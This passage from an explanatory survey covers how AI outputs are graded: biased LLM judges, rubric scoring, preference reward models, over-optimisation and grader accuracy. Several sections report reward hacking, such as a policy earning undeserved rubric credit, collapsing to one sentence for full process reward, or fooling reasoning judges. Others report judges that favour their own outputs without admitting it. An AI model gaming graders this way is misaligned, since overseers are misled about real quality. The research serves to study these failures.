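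But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using questions with checkable answers and examining pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen was seldom wrong on a problem that the other model got right. Judges showed less of this unjustified preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

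Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge whose own answer is 17 will prefer a reply of 17 whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65% and other models' wrong answers 42%, so 23 points of self-preference remained. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control.

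Roytburg and colleagues also reran the summary experiments. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average vote of 49% and other models' inferior summaries 67%, which is the opposite of self-preference. This result comes from only 59 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

### Outputs from similar models

The control may remove too much. If a judge prefers text that resembles its own, it will also favour wrong answers from similar models, and the subtraction will hide that preference.

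Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family, using models from four families, none of which graded its own outputs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of its votes, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54%, a bias of about 8 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's votes for Qwen with its average of 46% for the other families would put the bias at 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also the best. Yi's answers were the weakest, so the same comparison would hide the Yi judge's bias. It gave Yi answers 50% of its votes, about the same as it gave the rest, while the other judges gave them only 42%. Measured against the other judges, the bias was between 3 and 8 points for all four families.

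Judges also favor models from other families that answer similarly to them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answers, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judges then marked free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Having a different model grade a model's outputs therefore doesn't make the grading neutral.

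### Labels that judges use but don't mention

Labeling an output as a judge's own can be enough to create self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections rather than written text, which limits how much style can reveal about the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

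*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested other invented labels on six older judges. It gave each of two answers a label, such as the date "1950" or "2025", and then swapped the labels. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual explanations, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Judges also favoured answers attributed to experts or educated people, though labels for the supposed source had a smaller effect, 6 or 7 points for several judges on the factual questions.

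The judges' explanations rarely revealed these biases. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates, and no judge cited the source in more than about 2% of its explanations. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. A date can be relevant when judging factual text, since text from 1950 is more likely to be outdated, but it seems irrelevant to which story is better written. Each test used only 100 pairs, so the smaller shifts are uncertain.

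### Nine judges, about two votes

A vote among several judges should cancel out their individual quirks if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence implied, contradicted or left open another, using 1,000 sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge, at 71.8%.

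All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For k judges with an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the k correlated ones. Kohli measured an average φ of 0.391, so

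n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helps. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with one judge per family had 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9.

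Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. The problem may grow as models improve, because Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

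### How much the remedies help

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias from a win rate, as the 60% in the worked example shows. It doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't reveal which answer is better when the verdicts conflict. Evaluators usually count such pairs as ties, which would have discarded more than half of the verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' panel. Swapping also doesn't remove a judge's preference for similar models, since the judge favors their answers in either position.

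Length adjustment also has a large measured effect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a model that predicts verdicts partly from the difference in length, then calculates the win rate for answers of equal length. When one model was asked for concise or for verbose answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with one based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98. However, it can penalise answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

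Panels of judges improve accuracy less than their size suggests. In Kohli's main test, the panel's vote was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though finding that judge requires labelled data. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what it would be if the judges erred independently. Gupta and Joshi note that another study had more success with a method that models the correlations between judges' errors.

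Removing names, dates and other labels from the prompt takes almost no effort and prevents the judge from using them. Giving the judge a reference answer does more to improve its judgement. In Zheng and colleagues' maths comparisons, most of GPT-4's misjudgements disappeared once it had a reference solution. A reference should also reduce self-preference. The maths experiment didn't measure this, but most of the apparent self-preference in Roytburg and colleagues' tests seems to come from judges that can't tell which answer is right. For creative writing and other tasks without a correct answer, evaluators have to rely on the other remedies.

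## Grading against a written rubric

Two judges grading the same medical reply may disagree about what a good reply contains. A rubric is a written list of criteria that settles this in advance. The judge decides only which criteria the reply meets, and a formula turns those verdicts into a score.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose a user writes, "My father's speech is slurred and his left arm went weak half an hour ago. Should he take an aspirin?" These are signs of a stroke. Aspirin could do serious harm if the cause is bleeding in the brain, which only a scan can rule out, and swallowing may be unsafe. An invented rubric for this question might have four criteria:

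| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an emergency number now | +6 |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +4 |
| Suggests giving the father food or drink | −2 |
| Recommends giving aspirin | Blocking: the score is 0 |

A chatbot replies, "This could be a stroke, so call an ambulance now. Give him some water while you wait, but no aspirin unless a doctor says so." The reply meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 6 − 2 = 4 of 10 possible points, or 40%. A reply that gave both pieces of good advice and then recommended aspirin would earn 10 points, but the blocking criterion would reduce its score to 0.

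*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, uses the same basic formula. It adds up the points for all criteria met, divides by the sum of the positive points available, and raises any negative result to 0. Under this formula, a penalty of −10 for recommending aspirin would reduce any score to 0, because it cancels the highest possible total.

Other formulas need a separate blocking rule. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also give credit for every fault avoided:

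score = (positive points earned + penalty points avoided) / (all points, ignoring signs)

With −10 for aspirin, the reply that recommends it would score (10 + 2) / 22 = 55%. An empty reply would also score 55%, because it avoids both faults. (The problem doesn't arise in their own data, where every criterion has positive points.)

Experts can write the criteria, but writing them is slow. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write an average of about 7.5 criteria per question from reference answers. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

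*Autorubric* sends the judge one criterion at a time and lets it answer that it can't assess that criterion. The designer has to choose how that answer affects the score. If the judge couldn't assess the criterion about noting the time, and the designer chose to skip it, the chatbot's score would rise from 40% to 67% (4 / 6).

Narrow criteria can still be hard to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models check reports from AI research tools against 931 criteria, and the models disagreed on 21.5% of the verdicts. They disagreed more often about critical analysis (27.9%) than about whether a report listed the right things (14% to 15%). Both models ranked the three tools in the same order, but one gave OpenAI's tool a score of 62% and the other gave it 77%.

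### HealthBench and PaperBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations. To test graders, OpenAI had two to five physicians label whether each reply met a consensus criterion, for 29,511 judgements in all.

*MeditronFO* (2026) used these labels to test Gemma-4-31B, an open model. The model agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.698 compared with 0.672. The physicians' low score shows that experts often disagree even about narrow criteria.

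This test doesn't cover the criteria written for single conversations. Gemma graded those more leniently than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, but graded the consensus criteria more strictly. No single correction can therefore make the two graders' scores comparable.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote each rubric with an author of the paper being replicated, which took several weeks per paper. A rubric is a tree that divides the paper into its main contributions and then into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of the smallest requirements, and an expert who knows the paper should be able to check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each of these, and every higher level gets the weighted average of the parts below it. If one experiment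 counts for half of a paper's score and has ten equally weighted requirements, each requirement is worth 5% of the total.

The requirements cover whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results match the paper's. Agents therefore get credit for partial progress, but some of that credit goes to code that only looks correct. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a version that grades only the code.

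An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. On human-graded attempts at five papers, a judge based on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at a cost of $66 per attempt. The larger o1 reached 0.84 at $830 per attempt, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.59, and random verdicts scored 0.49. The F1 figures are for verdicts on single requirements, not for agents' total scores.

### One judgement or many

Researchers disagree about whether splitting a judgement into parts improves it. In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) propose natural-language unit tests, criteria that each check one property of a response. Expert raters agreed with each other substantially more when they rated responses against explicit tests than when they chose the response they preferred.

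The research organisation RAND came to a less favourable conclusion in April 2026. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared one judgement on a whole rubric with several alternatives, two of which split the rubric up. The table shows how far two of the five models were from the experts' grades on average, as a percentage of the grading scale:

| Task | GPT-4.1, one judgement | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one judgement | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
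|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| Ordering DNA online | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

RAND's summary says the single judgement reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure is relative to weaker grading models, not to splitting.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three non-expert graders on each of two tasks, using experts' grades as the standard. GPT-4.1 came about 3 points closer to the experts' essay grades than the non-experts did. On the biology questions, after adjusting for differences between graders, its 1.5-point lead wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

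The two findings are compatible, because people can agree on every part of a rubric even if the parts add up to the wrong total. The way the parts are added probably explains much of RAND's result. For the essays and the harmful requests, a model divided the rubric into sub-criteria, and the researchers fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples. The human graders had not added up sub-criteria. For the harmful requests, they had decided whether the response did what the user asked. A refusal doesn't, but it may still earn points on some sub-criteria.

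The experts had used lists of up to 22 items for the biology questions, so splitting followed their own method. It reduced the error of all three smaller models and slightly increased that of the two larger ones. With only 48 questions, Haiku's improvement is the only one that can be distinguished from noise. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. They tested no reasoning models, so the result may not hold for current judges.

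Other experiments also point to the scoring rule:

- Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own grading model picked the better of two responses 91.6% of the time on RewardBench with one overall judgement. Adding up separate tests with equal weights gave 90.5%, and weights learned from human preferences gave 93.5%.
- Gunjal and colleagues trained models on two kinds of reward. A single score from a judge that had read all the criteria worked better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts.
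- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, kept the criteria fixed and had language models judge them either one at a time or all together. How the models compared with two cheaper graders barely changed, while judging everything together cut costs by 18% to 45%.

Nobody has varied the task, the model and the scoring rule in one experiment. On the evidence so far, a designer can safely write narrow criteria, but should check the weighted sum of their scores against experts' overall grades before relying on it.

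### Cheaper judges, same mistakes

The cheaper graders in that comparison are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, low-priced language models on 5,003 verdicts that people had also given. Jev cost six cents for the whole set, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time. Yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On the HealthBench criteria, Jev was right 77.1% of the time, and the language models were right between 70.4% and 79.6% of the time.

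A decision model can handle the verdicts it is confident about and pass the rest to a language model. This saves money but hardly improves accuracy, because the two kinds of judge make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 of the errors that Jev was most confident about and found that the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Even with the best possible confidence threshold, combining Jev with one of these models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

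Some of these errors may come from what the criteria leave out. On language learners' essays, 36.3% of the human raters' grades were at the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev or any of the language models. The raters had their own instructions, while the judges read a version of the rubric that the researchers had written. If the raters followed conventions that this version doesn't mention, every judge that reads it will miss them. But the Decider's grades were much closer to the raters' on these essays, so missing conventions can't be the whole explanation. People had also disagreed with each other on most of the cases where Jev was confident but wrong.

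### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

Suppose the chatbot had repeated that the father's symptoms began half an hour ago, and the judge had credited it with telling the user to note the time. The judge would have misapplied a sound criterion. If the rubric didn't mention aspirin, however, the rubric would be at fault, because a judge could get every verdict right and still give full marks to a reply that recommended aspirin.

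Gunjal and colleagues include a faulty rubric as an example without noting the fault. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric, written by a model, awards 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A careful answer that pointed out the mistake could lose those points. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because it would only apply the faulty criterion more faithfully.

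Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two faults by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. The rubrics were the same. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and asked three stronger models to check them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. They also had models compare the overall quality of replies before and after training without seeing the rubric:

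| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medicine (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science (7-point scale) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. In about a third of the wrong credits, a criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. In another third, the judge inferred something that wasn't in the reply. Most of the rest went to replies that were on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required point. A constant bias in either judge would shift the figures equally throughout training, so it can't explain the rise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the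 same point about a similar measure.

The strong judge prevented most of this, but quality still fell. In medicine, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they graded without it. Training had made the replies more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate.

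The rubrics rewarded this style of writing. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model could gain points by adding material and lost little if some of it was false. The judges that worked without a rubric were also language models, and may rate long replies lower than patients or doctors would. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact sizes of the declines are uncertain.

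Gunjal and colleagues instead improved the rubric and kept the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. Training on rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers gave a HealthBench score of 32.0%. When the model could see reference answers, the score rose to 35.9%, about the same as with rubrics written by physicians (34.8%). Training on the judge's 1-to-10 scores without any rubric gave only 23.9%.

Penalties might discourage long, inaccurate replies, but they are hard to write because the rubric's author has to predict what a model will get wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. The model-written pitfalls may have been too vague to make a difference. HealthBench may also be a poor test of whether penalties help, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of the weight in its own rubrics rewards including something.

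## Reward models learned from human preferences and step labels

A reward model learns from people's choices between two outputs, so nobody has to put every criterion into words, as a rubric's author must. This is useful because people can often tell which output is better without being able to explain why. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer is changed to return one number for a whole output instead of predicting the next token.

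In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made learning from human preferences practical for large neural networks, after others had tried it on simpler tasks. In one experiment, they wanted a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring formula. They watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on the model's scores while they continued to compare clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. Developers of language models use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

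### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores r of two outputs into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

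Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, using the same log-loss as pretraining. For one comparison, it simplifies to

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Each vote pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other choice. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73% of people choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

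The size of the gap therefore depends on how reliably people prefer A, which is different from how much better A is. A small improvement that everyone notices produces a wider gap than a large one that half of them miss. A single careless answer on an obvious pair can also push the scores hard in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

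### What a score of 2.0 means

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0, 102 and 101, or −5 and −6 all predict a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first output, so a positive score doesn't mean that an output is good. The zero point can also differ between prompts, because both outputs in a training pair usually answer the same prompt. An output that scores 2.0 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on another.

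This is harmless in GRPO because GRPO subtracts the group's average. It matters to a developer who wants to accept or reject single answers, because they have to find a threshold using labelled examples. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers in such a test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The score predicts which output the people who supplied the comparisons would choose, not whether that output is correct, so an output can score well despite errors those people would miss.

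### Testing a reward model

The usual test gives a reward model outputs whose ranking is known and counts how often it puts the right one first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and previously unpublished. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A separate group of questions has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. Models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench, and the best reached 84.1%.

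Malik and colleagues then checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the models' picks correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

The results of training were much harder to predict from benchmark scores. Copies of one policy were trained with 17 reward models using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but among the reward models that suited the policy, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model, or from comparisons on different kinds of prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found a negative correlation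 between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of training.

The difference makes sense because picking the best of 16 outputs is nearly the same task as the benchmark, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of output. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues point to research showing that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training too, as one would expect if a policy learns nothing from outputs that all get the same score. A developer can use the benchmark to choose a reward model for selecting outputs, but only to rule out the worst reward models for training.

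### The over-optimisation curve

Christiano and colleagues found that training can go wrong when a policy moves beyond what its reward model has learned. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate outputs throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and tracked the gold score as well.

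They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is 0 if the new distribution of outputs is the same as the original policy's and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

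- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later damage, and both depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

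The small model's own score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than people want. Simple random error in the scores can't explain the fall, because under their assumptions it would make the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's score but never drop.

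Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to the reward, worked no better than stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar overoptimization curve for methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

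Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the value of extra comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

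They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with spread σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer should let the policy's distance from the original grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

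The experiments give stronger evidence that growth is very slow than that it follows this exact formula. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M (R² = 0.990) fitted almost as well as one based on the square root of log M (0.992), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and never trained a policy, so the result still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

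### Scoring each step

When answers are either right or wrong, a reward model can learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, and a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

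Suppose a model has to solve 5x = 2(3x − 7). It writes 5x = 6x − 7, failing to double the 7, and concludes that x = 7. A process reward model might give the first line 0.05 and the conclusion, which follows correctly from it, 0.95. These step scores show where the mistake is, whereas a low outcome score would show only that the answer is probably wrong.

To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is right, but it also penalises longer solutions. Five steps at 0.97 each give 86%, and twenty give 54%. Taking the lowest score avoids this, and some developers use the last step's score.

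The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers favoured solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since labels on these were the most useful for improving it. The finished model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing among many solutions to each. On more than 200 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

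The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both kinds of label. The model trained on step labels again did better. One reason is that outcome labels based on the final answer mark a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. But the researchers used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

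### Weaknesses of step-level scores

Step labels are expensive and hard to get right. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong. A cheaper method finishes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct, but it can credit a faulty step from which the model usually recovers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions recent work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools instead. Its own approach replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks whether each step returns the declared type of result, though a step can pass this check and still be a poor choice.

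A reward model can also be accurate on ordinary solutions but unreliable when they are rewritten. *EST-PRM* (2026) rewrote 4,687 maths solutions in ways that shouldn't affect their correctness and scored them with five public models. Some models were sensitive mainly to where a step appeared, and others to extra steps. The model that was most accurate on the original solutions could be among the less robust.

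Training on step scores exposes larger faults. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with the scores of Skywork's process reward model as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then had the trained model solve new problems and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics:

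| Solutions to the new problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, so this part of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but little of it can have come from better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

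Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so the rewording probably explains little of the drop. The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the reward model because the policy could solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with, so even a perfect grader would have had few correct solutions to reward.

A second run, with a process reward model from Qwen, failed more obviously. That model is used to find the first mistake in a solution, and the reward is the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence earned the full reward because it contains no mistake.

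*VeriGate* (2026) warns against using such models as the main reward. In the same paper, Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from 71% to 31% on school maths. They propose using the step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed and would otherwise get a reward of 0, so that final answers decide most of the rewards.

### A number or written reasons first

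A standard reward model returns its number in a single pass. A generative scorer writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, as many prompted judges do. RewardBench 2 tested both kinds in 2025:

| Grader | Average | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters, number only) | 84.1 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | 79.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
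| Claude Opus 4 (prompted judge) | 76.5 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

A small specialised reward model beat much larger general models on average, but Gemini was far better at maths, where a grader benefits from working through the problem. Current judges would probably score higher. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models check steps less well than models that write a critique of each step. The same finding is that process reward models perform poorly on problems harder than those they were trained on.

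Having the scorer write out its reasoning may also reduce the need for step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a scorer to reason about a solution and then judge whether its final answer is right, and rewards only that judgement. Reasoning that finds the faulty step is more likely to end in the right verdict, so the scorer also gets better at checking steps. This depends on faulty steps leading to wrong answers, so the reward is misleading when two mistakes cancel out.

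It is less clear which kind is safer as a reward. Gupta and Joshi studied checkers that compare answers with a reference. They report that simple patterns fooled generative checkers in up to 77.9% of cases, while checkers that return only a score resisted them. During training, a policy learned to exploit a generative checker but not a score-only one. In a study of open-ended tasks, policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the stronger gold judge used as ground truth, but they had learned to write outputs that fooled it too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. In an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, which used a gold model in place of people, those high scores would have counted as real improvement.

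## Measuring a grader and correcting its scores

A policy that learns to fool one grader may also fool a stronger one, so comparing graders with each other can miss a fault they share. Evaluators usually compare a grader with people instead. They have people label a random sample of outputs as correct or wrong without seeing the grader's verdicts. They then calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, because a useless grader can still have a high overall agreement rate.

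### Why 90% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct, and two graders mark them all:

| Grader | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement with labels | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Errs on a tenth of each kind | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 0.59 |

Cohen's κ corrects for the agreement that would arise if the grader handed out the same number of passes at random:

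κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the grader that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. But κ depends on the sample as well as the grader. If half the outputs were correct, the other grader's κ would be 0.80, even with the same error rates. Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.80 for that grader on either sample and 0 for the grader that accepts everything.

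High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a system's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when two systems' scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). GPT-4 agrees with experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, so the scores would have to differ by more than 30 percentage points.

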